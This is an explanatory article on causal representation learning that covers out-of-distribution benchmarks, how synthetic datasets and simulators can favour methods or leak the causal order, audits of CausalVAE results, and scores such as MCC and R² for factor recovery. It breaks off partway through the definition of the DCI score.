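# Out-of-distribution benchmarks for causal representation learning, and how toy and synthetic datasets can mislead

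## What causal representations promise and how a benchmark tests it

Causal representation learning (CRL) tries to recover, from raw observations such as images, the variables that produced them and the causal relations among those variables. For example, a person looking at a scene thinks of a cup and a lamp, and of what would happen if someone moved the lamp, rather than of pixels. The main practical reason to want a model that represents such variables is that it should keep working when conditions change, on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different distribution than the training data. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution. An OOD benchmark is a fixed test of whether a model keeps working in this way, in which the training and test data deliberately differ.

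### Factors, mixing and causes

Formally, the factors of variation are a list of numbers z = (z₁, …, zₙ) for underlying quantities, such as an object's size or colour, that help determine an observation. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a widely used set of generated images that has six factors: the object's size, shape and colour, the wall colour, the floor colour and the viewing angle. A mixing function g turns the factors into data, x = g(z). It is a rendering program for generated images, and the physics of light plus a camera for photographs. The learner usually receives only x. It tries to undo g by training an encoder, which maps x to a representation, or code. A downstream predictor then uses the code to solve a task.

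Factors can influence one another. In an example that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a pendulum swings in front of a light, and the position of the light and the angle of the pendulum together fix where the shadow falls and how long it is. A causal graph records such facts with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each factor takes its value from a mechanism, zᵢ := fᵢ(parents of zᵢ, uᵢ), where the parents are the direct causes and uᵢ is a noise term independent of the other noise terms. The joint distribution then splits into one piece per mechanism:

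P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁ | parents of z₁) × … × P(zₙ | parents of zₙ)

An intervention is an outside change to one variable or mechanism that leaves the other mechanisms as they were. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value and removes the arrows into it in the causal graph, while a soft one only changes how the variable responds to its causes. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference between intervening and observing with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. If a farmer observes that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, the running time is evidence about the season, and so about rain, and both affect how slippery the pavement is. If the farmer sets the sprinkler to ten minutes by hand, the running time is no longer evidence about the season. The distribution of slipperiness therefore differs between the two cases,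 although the sprinkler ran equally long in both.

### Disentangled, modular, identifiable

These three words often appear together and are easily confused. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own separate part of the code. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) defines this precisely: up to reordering, each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true factor. Earlier researchers instead required the coordinates to be statistically independent. Independence is too weak to single out the true factors, which is why purely unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions. It is also the wrong requirement for the pendulum, whose factors depend on each other.

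Suppose size and colour are correlated among the objects in a warehouse, and an encoder gives each its own coordinate, so the code is disentangled. Size might cause colour, for example if the factory paints large items blue, or colour might cause size, if the colour of the raw material decides how large an item the factory makes. We cannot tell which from the code, because by the chain rule of probability the same joint distribution equals both P(size) × P(colour | size) and P(colour) × P(size | colour), and each product fits a different causal graph. An intervention could help, such as changing the colour of the material before production and checking whether the sizes change.

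Suppose a different encoder outputs the sum of size and colour (with colour as a number) in one coordinate and their difference in the other. This code is entangled, because changing an object's colour changes both coordinates. But an engineer can still attach two modules that each read both coordinates, one to compute the object's weight and one to compute its reflectance, and she can replace the reflectance module without changing the other. The network is modular because each part handles one mechanism, and she can change or reuse a part without changing the rest. "Modular" is also used more loosely, and *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) finds no universally agreed definition of modularity beyond an entity that breaks down into sub-entities. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looks inside trained networks for two properties, neither of which requires a disentangled code: specialisation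 to a function, and reuse of the same part wherever that function recurs.

Identifiability belongs to a learning problem rather than to a trained network. It is a proof that, under stated assumptions and with unlimited data, a learner can recover the true factors up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. The need for a proof comes from a simple manoeuvre. For any invertible function m,

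x = g(z) = g(m⁻¹(m(z))),

so the scrambled factors m(z), together with the adjusted mixing function g∘m⁻¹, produce exactly the same data as the true pair. An identifiability theorem restricts g or the distribution of z, or adds data from interventions, until only harmless choices of m remain. Moran and Aragam keep identifying the factors apart from identifying the graph, since neither implies the other. Some theorems promise less than single factors: Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe recovery of whole blocks of factors as weaker but often more realistic. For reasons like these, *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) asks that any identifiability claim name the component it covers and the use it serves.

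Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that an identifiable model can have no predictive power and that a non-identifiable model can predict very well. Showing that recovered factors make a model robust therefore takes a separate argument.

### Why separating mechanisms should help

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard argument for causal representations. It assumes that mechanisms are independent of each other and that most changes in the world affect few of them. It concludes that a model that keeps the mechanisms separate needs to adjust only a few of its parts after a change.

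Independence here means that the process generating the data consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another. The variables may still depend strongly on each other. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, the altitude A of a weather station influences its temperature T, and the physics behind P(T | A) is roughly the same in Austria and Switzerland even if their stations are at different altitudes.

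An invented example shows the advantage of modelling in the causal direction. In both countries, a high station is cold with probability 0.9 and a low one with probability 0.2, but half the stations are high in the first country and only a fifth in the second. A model built as P(A) × P(T | A) needs only one number changed for the second country, the share of high stations. If the model is built as P(T) × P(A | T) instead, every number has to change. The share of cold stations falls from 0.55 to 0.34, for example, and the chance that a cold station is high falls from about 0.82 to 0.53. Both models describe each country perfectly well, and differ only in how much has to change between countries.

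*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) makes a similar point with a ball on a sloping track, where the starting position is the cause and the speed further down is the effect. An experimenter can easily change the starting position without changing the track. But they would have to change both the starting positions and the track in a coordinated way to alter the distribution of speeds while keeping the reverse relation, from speed to position, the same.

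Independence fails where parts of a system respond to each other's changes. Lange and Kording note that one cannot always change a single mechanism without affecting the rest. Feedback causes a related problem. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows that in systems at equilibrium, different interventions that force a variable to the same value can have different effects. For example, one can cool a heated room to 18 degrees by opening a window or by turning down the thermostat, but the heater's output will differ. "Set the temperature to 18" is therefore not a well-defined intervention. Lange and Kording add that similar things share causal properties, so knowing how cups behave tells a person a lot about bowls. This violates the assumption that one mechanism gives no information about another, but it is hardly a problem for transferring knowledge.

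The premise about few changes is called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually do not affect all the causal mechanisms at once. When a finger knocks over a cube, many pixels change, but in the causal description only the positions of the finger and the cube do. This is a hypothesis about the world, and methods published in 2026 still assume it. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds it into a prior that favours small probabilities of change, and *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that any given mechanism differs between two contexts with a probability below one half.

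The assumption that shifts are sparse would be false if most real shifts were dense. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, describe teams that repeat a study under the same protocol and still get different data, because many small, unintended deviations affect every part of the distribution. Under such shifts, there may be no invariant representation. A sparse shift can also look dense in the data. If a hidden common cause of two measured variables changes, the observed relations of both variables may change even though only one mechanism did. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* therefore distinguishes intrinsic from observed shifts.

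Schölkopf and colleagues reason that if most modules carry over to a new environment, a learner should need fewer examples to adapt. This can fail even when mechanisms are independent and shifts are sparse. If the model's variables are mixtures of the true ones, a change to one true factor spreads over many parts of the model, as with the sum-and-difference code. If the change hits the mixing function, say through a new camera that the code has no variable for, the encoder may stop working and everything that depends on its output gets worse. A causal model may also have no advantage over a large model trained on very diverse data. Schölkopf and colleagues concede that bigger models trained on bigger datasets often do well on OOD benchmarks in the short term. They claim only that where the causal assumptions hold, a learner that ignores them should do worse than one that uses them.

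### Red and blue: the five parts of a benchmark

Schölkopf and colleagues also warn that the usual training and test sets may not be enough to evaluate causal claims. A benchmark for these claims has five parts: the data generator, the split between training and test, the learner, the task and the score. The choice made for each part can decide the result. One small scene can illustrate all five.

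The data generator picks an object's size, small or large with equal probability, then picks a colour that depends on the size, and renders an image. Its designer knows the whole causal graph. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the general method for creating synthetic OOD data, in which the designer writes down a graph and lets an environment variable alter some of its arrows.

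The split uses one such alteration. Small objects are red and large ones blue in training, and the pairing is reversed at test. This is an intervention on P(colour | size), while the distribution of sizes and the renderer stay the same. The designer chose to make the shift sparse, so a model's success on it cannot show that shifts elsewhere are sparse.

The learner consists of the encoder, its downstream predictor and the method used to train them. The usual baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises average error on the training data. A CRL method adds to ERM, and Li and colleagues write its objective as a term for the information the code must keep plus a weighted term for the structure it must have. The benchmark must also specify what else the learner receives, such as environment labels or pairs of images from before and after an intervention, and whether developers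 may tune the learner on test data. Yu and colleagues single out this leak of test data as a source of unfair comparisons.

Suppose the task is to say whether the object is small or large. Two simple rules solve it in training. One uses the object's size, and the other is a shortcut that uses its colour and classifies blue objects as large.

| Object | Where it appears | Answer from colour | Answer from size |
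|---|---|---|---|
| small, red | training | small | small |
| large, blue | training | large | large |
| small, blue | test | large | small |
| large, red | test | small | large |

Both rules reach 100% accuracy in training. At test, the size rule stays at 100% and the colour rule drops to zero. The link between colour and size is a spurious correlation, meaning that it helps prediction in training but can change or vanish elsewhere.

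However, the training images provide no reason to prefer the size rule. A perfectly disentangled code, with size in one coordinate and colour in the other, doesn't provide one either, because the downstream predictor can reach zero training error using either coordinate. The encoder has the same difficulty in separating size from colour, because if every small object is red, the two are the same distinction in the training data. Something else has to resolve the ambiguity, such as a few small blue objects, an intervention on colour, or a built-in preference.

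A looser pairing does not always help. Suppose colour matches size in 95% of training images, and the images are so blurred that a model can read the size correctly only 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to colour. When the two clues disagree, colour is more likely to be right. The most accurate rule in training is therefore to follow colour every time, which scores 95% in training and 5% after the reversal. ERM's objective favours this rule because it rewards low training error.

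Training on several environments can reveal the shortcut. Yu and colleagues cite a toy problem in which a cause X has variance E², the target Y equals X plus noise of variance E², and a by-product S equals Y plus noise of variance 1. E differs between environments. A regression of Y on X alone has slope 1 in every environment. A regression of Y on S alone has slope 2E² / (2E² + 1), which is about 0.67 for E = 1 and 0.95 for E = 3. A learner can detect this change by comparing environments, but not if it pools all the data.

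The score needs as much thought as the split. An average over test images can hide a complete failure on a rare combination, so some benchmarks report the worst group instead. Schölkopf and colleagues define a stricter target, the largest expected error over a whole set of interventions:

worst-case risk = max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(y, prediction from x)]

Here 𝒫 contains every distribution that the allowed interventions can produce. A single reversed test set samples only one of them. If the training environments do not cover the possible environments, the error on those left out can be arbitrarily large. Low accuracy also does not show which part of the model failed. The encoder may represent small blue objects incorrectly because the training data contained none, or it may represent them correctly and pass them to a predictor that uses colour. Scores that compare the learned representation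 with the true factors can help distinguish these cases.

According to the theory, a causal representation should also help a model recover quickly after a shift, which accuracy straight after the shift doesn't measure. Suppose the task is instead to guess the colour from grey-scale images. This task depends on the mechanism that changed, so even a model with perfect knowledge of size will get every test image wrong. But its encoder still works, and it has to relearn only a table with two entries. One or two labelled examples of each size would be enough for that. To measure how quickly a model recovers, a benchmark has to let it adapt and count the examples it needs.

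## How synthetic data are made and what they leave out

Most images used to test causal representations come from a program that also stores the true factor values, so researchers can compare them with what a model learned. But the generator often satisfies exactly the assumptions of the method being tested. In that case, a good result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

### The standard datasets

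dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D come from research on disentanglement. Each dSprites image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. The dataset contains every combination once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Shapes3D, the six-factor dataset with coloured walls and floors from the previous section, is also a complete grid. So is MPI3D, which shows an object on a robot arm, in simulated versions and in real photographs.

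No factor in these three datasets causes another, so *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu et al., 2020) introduced two datasets with causal links. In Pendulum, the scene with the light and the shadow, the program samples the angles of the light and the pendulum independently and computes the shadow by trigonometry. Flow shows a ball in a cup of water that has a hole in its side. A bigger ball raises the water, and the water's height and the hole's position determine how the water flows out. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) introduced Causal3DIdent, which has more visually complex rendered images and many causal dependencies among its factors.

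CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of about 10,000 people. Each photograph has 40 yes/no labels, such as "smiling" or "bald". Unlike synthetic data, the photographs were not generated from known causes, so CRL researchers pick a few labels and assume a causal graph among them.

| Dataset | Factors | Images | Pixels | Dependence between factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5: shape, size, orientation, two positions | 737,280 | 64 × 64 | none |
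| Shapes3D | 6: object size, shape and colour, wall and floor colour, viewing angle | 480,000 | 64 × 64 | none |
| MPI3D | 7, including object colour, shape and size | over 1 million | 64 × 64 | none |
| Pendulum | 4: light, pendulum angle, shadow length and position | about 7,000 | 96 × 96 | light and pendulum fix the shadow |
| Flow | 4: ball size, water height, hole position, water flow | about 8,000 | 96 × 96 | ball → height; height and hole → flow |
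| CelebA (SMILE) | 4 binary: gender, smile, eyes open, mouth open | chosen by each team | varies | assumed, e.g. smile → mouth open |
| CelebA (BEARD) | 4 binary: age, gender, bald, beard | chosen by each team | varies | assumed, e.g. age → bald |

Researchers also change these datasets before using them. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023), for example, uses Pendulum at 64 × 64 pixels and adds a third CelebA subset built around attractiveness. Larger images don't always mean more factors. Causal Circuit, one of the datasets in *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023), has images of 512 × 512 pixels but only four factors: the position of a robot arm and the brightness of three lights.

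### How a generator can favour a method

Data with perfectly independent factors suit any method that pushes its learned coordinates towards independence, as most disentanglement methods do. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* that all the usual disentanglement datasets have independent factors. Such independence is rare in other data; taller people, for example, tend to have longer feet.

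A complete grid also means that the model is rarely tested on unfamiliar combinations of factors. If dSprites is split at random, almost every test image differs from some training images by only one small step in one factor. In many real systems, some combinations are impossible. In the robot-finger dataset that Dittadi and colleagues built in response, the finger cannot pass through the cube it pushes.

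Rendering is usually free of noise, so the same factor values always produce the same pixels. It is also nearly invertible, meaning that the values can be recovered from the image. Identifiability theorems commonly assume invertibility, but it fails when one object hides another. If a cup hides a spoon, for example, no encoder can work out the spoon's position from that image alone. Even dSprites has a small exception, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

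The developer of a toy benchmark also knows how many factors there are. Yang and colleagues gave every model in their comparison a code that matched the four labelled concepts. For a photograph of a street, the number of factors is unknown, and a code with too few parts has to merge factors or drop some. Pendulum shows that the number can be a choice even in a simulation. Its images have four labels, but the two angles determine everything else, so a code with two coordinates could redraw every image perfectly, and the labels are the only reason to represent the shadow separately.

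Researchers who propose a method often also build the data they test it on. It is reasonable to test a method where its assumptions hold, but comparisons with rival methods need care. CausalVAE is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws the image from it. Its training pulls each part of the code towards one of the four labels. Yang and colleagues scored how closely the code tracks those labels using the maximal information coefficient (MIC), here on a scale from 0 to 100. CausalVAE scored 95.1 on Pendulum, while three models trained without labels scored between 21 and 23. Nearly all of this advantage seems to have come from the labels, because a VAE that received the labels but lacked CausalVAE's causal layer scored 93.8 on Pendulum and did slightly better than CausalVAE on Flow, with 75.5 against 72.1.

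### Why independence is not enough

Much of this caution goes back to *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). At the time, many researchers hoped that a model could find the true factors from images alone if its training favoured independent coordinates. Locatello and colleagues proved that this cannot work in general.

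A case with two factors shows why. Suppose size and colour are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Define

a = (size + colour) / √2 and b = (size − colour) / √2.

Then a and b are also independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. A generator that starts from a and b can produce the same images, so a learner cannot identify size and colour just by requiring its coordinates to be independent. More generally, the theorem shows that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution, in which every new coordinate depends on every true factor.

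Despite the theorem, unsupervised disentanglement can still work on a particular dataset if the method's built-in preferences happen to suit the data. To test whether existing methods had such preferences, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six strengths of the term that encourages disentanglement, 50 random seeds (which set the random choices in training, such as the initial weights) and seven datasets.

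The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A lucky seed often outweighed a poor choice of settings. Choosing settings without labels was hardly better than guessing. The setting that scored best on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another dataset in 59.3% of trials. This fell to 54.9% when the disentanglement metric also changed.

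They also tested whether a predictor needs fewer labelled examples when its input is more disentangled. They divided accuracy after 100 examples by accuracy after 10,000 and found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably come with a higher ratio. This evidence is limited because, as the researchers acknowledge, few of the models were well disentangled. Their longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores disagree systematically about which models are disentangled.

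Researchers have since relied more on extra information, such as labels, interventions, or pairs of images that differ in few factors. Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 models on the robot-finger images and obtained highly disentangled codes only when they trained on such pairs.

### What correlated factors do to a learned code

The sweep by Locatello and colleagues used independent factors throughout. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, asked what happens when that assumption fails. They took dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D and sampled the training images so that one pair of factors, c₁ and c₂, was correlated:

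p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

Here α adjusts for the different ranges of the two factors, and σ sets how far the pair can deviate from a straight line, so a small σ means a strong correlation. All other factors stayed independent.

When the true factors are correlated, the training objective of a standard VAE can favor an entangled code. The model assumes that the coordinates of its code are independent, and it is trained to give the training images a high probability. Suppose large objects mostly appear at large viewing angles. If one coordinate held the size and another the angle, the model would overestimate how often large objects appear at small angles. It can fit the data better with one coordinate for "large size and large angle together" and another for deviations from that pattern. Träuble and colleagues prove that, when the true factors are correlated and a smooth invertible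 map can turn them into independent coordinates, such a model reaches the best possible fit only if its code is entangled.

The results from 4,260 models were consistent with this. On Shapes3D, the researchers measured how hard it was to separate object size from viewing angle in the code. With the strongest correlation, the score was 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the uncorrelated pairs of factors. It fell to 0.13 with a weak correlation and 0.08 with none. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets (0.17 against 0.13 on dSprites, for instance). Standard disentanglement scores were not enough to reveal the problem because they average over all factors.

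An entangled code can sometimes handle new combinations of factors, which complicates the case for disentanglement. Träuble and colleagues tested a model that had mixed size and angle on images with combinations that had practically zero probability in training. The model redrew them correctly, and their codes extended the regular grid formed by the training images. But only a few models were examined this closely, and redrawing an image is a different task from predicting something about it.

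The entanglement was also fairly easy to repair. With 100 labelled images, a linear correction lowered the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even though the factors were still correlated across the pairs. However, *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even a model trained with full labels can fail if training also forces the parts of its code to be independent, since independent parts cannot represent correlated factors. It proposes requiring conditional independence instead. Newer datasets include dependent factors from the start. One of them, CausalVerse, is a collection of far more realistic simulated scenes.

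### Accidental clues in simulated data

A generator can also give away the answer by accident. The clearest example comes from causal discovery, the task of finding the causal graph among variables that are already measured. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that a common way of simulating such data leaves the causal order visible in the variances. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.)

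Take a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ in which X₁ has variance 1 and every noise term is independent with variance 1:

- X₂ = 2·X₁ + noise, so its variance is 4 + 1 = 5.
- X₃ = X₂ + noise, so its variance is 5 + 1 = 6.

Sorting the variables by variance gives X₁, X₂, X₃, which is the causal order, without any causal reasoning. If we standardise the data by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, all three variances equal 1 and we can no longer find the order by sorting. A change of units can even make sorting misleading. If X₁ was in centimetres and we convert it to millimetres, its variance becomes 100 and it moves to the end of the order, although the causes are the same.

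Reisach and colleagues use "varsortability" for the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It is 1 in the example, and 0.5 corresponds to chance. In their simulations, which followed common practice, it averaged above 0.94. One reason is that simulators typically draw the absolute strength of each arrow from between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of the arrows are then stronger than 1, and that strength alone makes the effect more variable than the cause.

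They then wrote a deliberately naive algorithm that sorts variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent discovery algorithms. After the data were standardised, it performed about as well as it would with the variables in random order, and NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM also did far worse. On real measurements of proteins in cells, varsortability was only 0.57, and the pattern from the simulations did not appear consistently.

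Standardising doesn't remove every clue to the causal direction. In the chain above, the correlation is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 between X₁ and X₂ and √(5/6) ≈ 0.91 between X₂ and X₃. Correlations between neighbouring variables in such simulated chains tend to grow in the causal direction, because variance from earlier variables accumulates while the noise stays about the same size. Reisach and colleagues found that guessing the direction from this trend is right more often than chance, even on standardised data.

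These results concern observed variables, so the warning extends to CRL only by analogy. A CRL method takes images as input and usually recovers factors only up to rescaling, so it cannot simply sort them by variance. But a simulator that draws hidden causal models in the same way may leave similar regularities in them. The parallel is closer for CausalVAE, which first learns its graph from the labels by minimising squared error while forbidding cycles, much as NOTEARS does. Rescaling the labels would be an easy way to check its graphs.

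### An audit of the causal datasets

*Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data* (Sadeghi and Abd Almageed, 2026) examines the datasets that CRL researchers use and proposes four criteria for them. A dataset should contain all three basic causal patterns: chains (A → B → C), forks (A ← B → C) and colliders (A → B ← C). It should have enough variables, both numerical and categorical, and these should correspond to real phenomena. It should also contain confounders, which are variables that influence both a cause and its effect.

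None of the common synthetic datasets meets all four criteria. Pendulum has no chain, Flow has no fork, and both have only four variables, all numerical. Two newer datasets of shadows have more variables, including categorical ones, but lack chains. None of these four datasets has a confounder. The criteria are reasonable, but Sadeghi and Abd Almageed derived them from what real systems look like and did not test whether models trained on richer datasets transfer better.

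Sadeghi and Abd Almageed are harsher about CelebA, where the assumed graphs may be wrong. The SMILE graph has an arrow from gender to eyes open, for which they see no biological or behavioural basis. They also object to the arrow from age to baldness because some young people are bald and some old people are not. This is less convincing, since a cause only has to change the probability of its effect. A statistical test provides better evidence against the graphs, which imply that age and gender are independent in BEARD and that gender and smiling are independent in SMILE. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that both pairs are clearly dependent, and removed photographs until the dependence disappeared. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed suggest that a hidden confounder may be responsible for the dependence, in which case the filtered data fit the graph only because of how the photographs were selected.

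In the audit, the researchers also tried to combine the many scores in use into one number. They trained three models on Pendulum and computed eight measures of reconstruction, disentanglement and the realism of images generated after interventions. They combined these in an "origami plot", which places each measure on a spoke of a wheel so that models can be compared by the enclosed area. The plot inserts a fixed point between neighbouring spokes so that the area does not depend on their order. The β-VAE, which uses neither labels nor a causal graph, scored 0.590, compared with 0.586 for a VAE with labels and 0.534 for CausalVAE.

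This number deserves less weight than its geometry suggests. With the inserted points, the area is proportional to the sum of the eight measures, so the normalised score is just their average. Four measures concern disentanglement, three concern image quality, and none concerns the causal graph or performance under a shift. The image-quality measures are also scaled from the worst to the best of the three models, so adding a fourth could change every model's score. CausalVAE tracked the labels best and came last mainly because its images were poor.

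The most useful part of the audit is a rerun of CausalVAE from its public code. Over ten runs on Pendulum, the average MIC was 69.1 with a standard deviation of 21.7, while Yang and colleagues had reported 95.1 and 2.4. The best five runs averaged only 81.2. On Flow, the average was 57.3, compared with the reported 72.1, although the best five runs reached 74.1. CausalVAE, a supervised causal model, thus shows the same dependence on chance that Locatello and colleagues found in unsupervised models.

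The baseline scores also changed. The VAE with labels but no causal layer scored 93.8 in the original comparison and 43.3 in the audit. The causal layer therefore seems to matter a great deal in the audit but hardly at all in the original comparison. Differences in implementation may explain this, but the published results do not yet settle what makes CausalVAE work.

The public code covers only the synthetic datasets, so nobody could rerun the CelebA experiments in the same way. Papers on CelebA are also hard to compare. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed list studies that used 20,000, 30,000 and more than 200,000 of the photographs, often without identifying which ones.

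### From one simulator to many

A single hand-made dataset can favour one method, and one remedy is to generate many datasets. The program in *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) does this for tables of causal variables, not images. The user specifies a range of causal graphs, mechanisms, noise distributions and sample sizes, along with the causal questions to ask. The program then draws causal models at random from that range and computes the true answers. The researchers compared its output with 11 hand-made models from an earlier benchmark and found that the hand-made models covered only a small part of the variety in the program's output.

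The ranking of methods for estimating the average effect of an intervention changed with the kind of mechanism. With linear mechanisms, a method called DCM had the lowest mean error of four, 0.153, while the others were between 0.42 and 0.46. One of those others, VACA, also failed to produce an answer in 53% of the linear cases. With small neural networks as mechanisms, VACA had the lowest error, 0.009, and DCM had the highest, 0.028. Either method could therefore have looked best in a study that used only one of these settings. All four methods use neural networks themselves, and Panayiotou and colleagues suspect that this partly explains their lower errors on the neural mechanisms.

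Training on varied simulations still doesn't guarantee success on real data. In *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined AVICI, a neural network trained on a wide range of simulated datasets to output the causal graph behind each. They scored it by AUROC, which is 100 if the network ranks every true arrow above every false one and about 50 if it guesses. AVICI scored 97.8 on one family of simulated data, but 62.3 on real protein measurements from the same source that Reisach and colleagues had used. PC, a classical algorithm that needs no training, scored 67.1 on the protein data.

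The real data come from a single dataset of 11 proteins, and its reference graph rests on biologists' consensus, so the exact size of the gap means little. The gap's likely causes are easier to study in simulation. Deng and colleagues changed the graph type, the mechanisms or the noise between training and test. Each change reduced accuracy, and new mechanisms reduced it most. Accuracy also fell when the training data included every graph type, mechanism and noise type used in the test, but not in the same combination. The variables in this study are observed, as they are in Reisach and colleagues' work. A CRL method has to find the variables as well, so it has at least as many ways to depend on its simulator.

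### What synthetic data are good for

Most of the problems in this section were found using synthetic data. Träuble and colleagues showed that correlation causes entanglement by varying σ and holding everything else fixed. In photographs of people, stronger correlations would have come with different people, lighting and cameras. The researchers also had to know the true factors to measure the entanglement.

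Simulations also make it easy to refute a claim. If a method fails on data that satisfy all its assumptions, there is little reason to try it on a hospital's scans. Success is weaker evidence, but researchers can make it more informative by using the simulator to break one assumption at a time, such as by adding noise, hiding an object or removing some combinations. A method that still works after several such changes has passed a much harder test than one that does well on the original grid.

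Researchers need a simulator to check a model's predictions of counterfactuals, meaning how a particular scene would have looked if one cause had been different. They can keep all the random draws, change the angle of the light, render the scene again and compare the result pixel by pixel with the model's answer. Physical test systems such as the light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causes experimenters control, allow real interventions, but nobody can repeat the same moment with a different light.

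## How recovery of the true factors is scored

Researchers score how well an encoder recovers the true factors by running it on images with known factor values z₁, …, zₙ and comparing these values with the learned coordinates ẑ₁, …, ẑₘ. Harmless changes to the learned coordinates, such as reordering and rescaling, must not lower the score. The common scores differ in which other changes lower them, so the same learned coordinates can score perfectly on one and poorly on another.

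*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on CRL and the closely related field of nonlinear independent component analysis. The mean correlation coefficient was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two. Papers from autumn 2026, such as *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026), still use the mean correlation coefficient and R².

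### Correlation and prediction: MCC and R²

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) starts from a table of correlations between every true factor and every learned coordinate, ignoring signs. An algorithm then pairs each factor with a coordinate of its own so that the total correlation is as high as possible. MCC is the average over these pairs:

MCC = (1/n) × max over pairings π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

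With the usual Pearson correlation, a score of 1 means that every factor has a coordinate that is a rescaled copy of it. A curved transformation lowers the score even if it is invertible. If size follows a standard normal distribution and its coordinate is size cubed, the correlation is only 3/√15 ≈ 0.77. Spearman's rank correlation, which some researchers use instead, would be 1.

R² measures how well a regression f can predict a block of true factors z_b from a block of learned coordinates ẑ_b:

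R² = 1 − Var(z_b − f(ẑ_b)) / Var(z_b)

When there are several factors, researchers usually average their R² scores. A score of 1 means the code contains everything needed to compute the block, and 0 means f does no better than always guessing the mean. Since R² requires no one-to-one pairing, it suits theorems that guarantee only the recovery of whole blocks. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, uses MCC for single factors and R² for blocks.

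Two small examples show how far the scores can diverge. In the first, size and colour are independent with variance 1, and the encoder rotates them by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (size + colour) / √2 and ẑ₂ = (size − colour) / √2

Every correlation between a factor and a coordinate has absolute value 1/√2, so MCC is 0.71 for either pairing. R² is 1, however, because size equals (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂) / √2 and colour equals (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂) / √2. The code contains all the information about both factors, but each coordinate mixes the two. No rotation of two such factors can give a lower MCC, so a score of 0.71 here does not indicate partial success.

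In the second example, size and colour have a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder copies size into both slots. Size has a correlation of 1 with its slot, and colour has a correlation of 0.9 with the other slot. MCC is (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95, although the encoder did not separate colour from size. R² is also high, at 1 for size and 0.9² = 0.81 for colour.

The second encoder's MCC would drop to 0.5 on images in which size and colour are uncorrelated. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) therefore trains models on correlated data but scores them on uncorrelated samples. This requires images of the rare combinations of factors, which are easier to get from a simulator than from a hospital.

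Correlation between the factors can also change an encoder's MCC when the encoder stays the same. Suppose ẑ₁ = size + ½ colour and ẑ₂ = ½ size + colour. A formula that Joshi and colleagues derive gives an MCC of 0.89 if the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. For the 45-degree code, the same change lowers the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60, because the difference between two strongly correlated factors correlates only weakly with either of them. We therefore cannot compare MCC values across datasets without knowing how strongly the factors are correlated.

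### Two disentanglement scores: DCI and MIG

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. For each true factor, researchers train a predictor on all the learned coordinates and record how much it relies on each one. This gives a table of importances Rᵢⱼ for coordinate i and factor j. Dividing each row by its sum gives shares pᵢⱼ, and the disentanglement of coordinate i is

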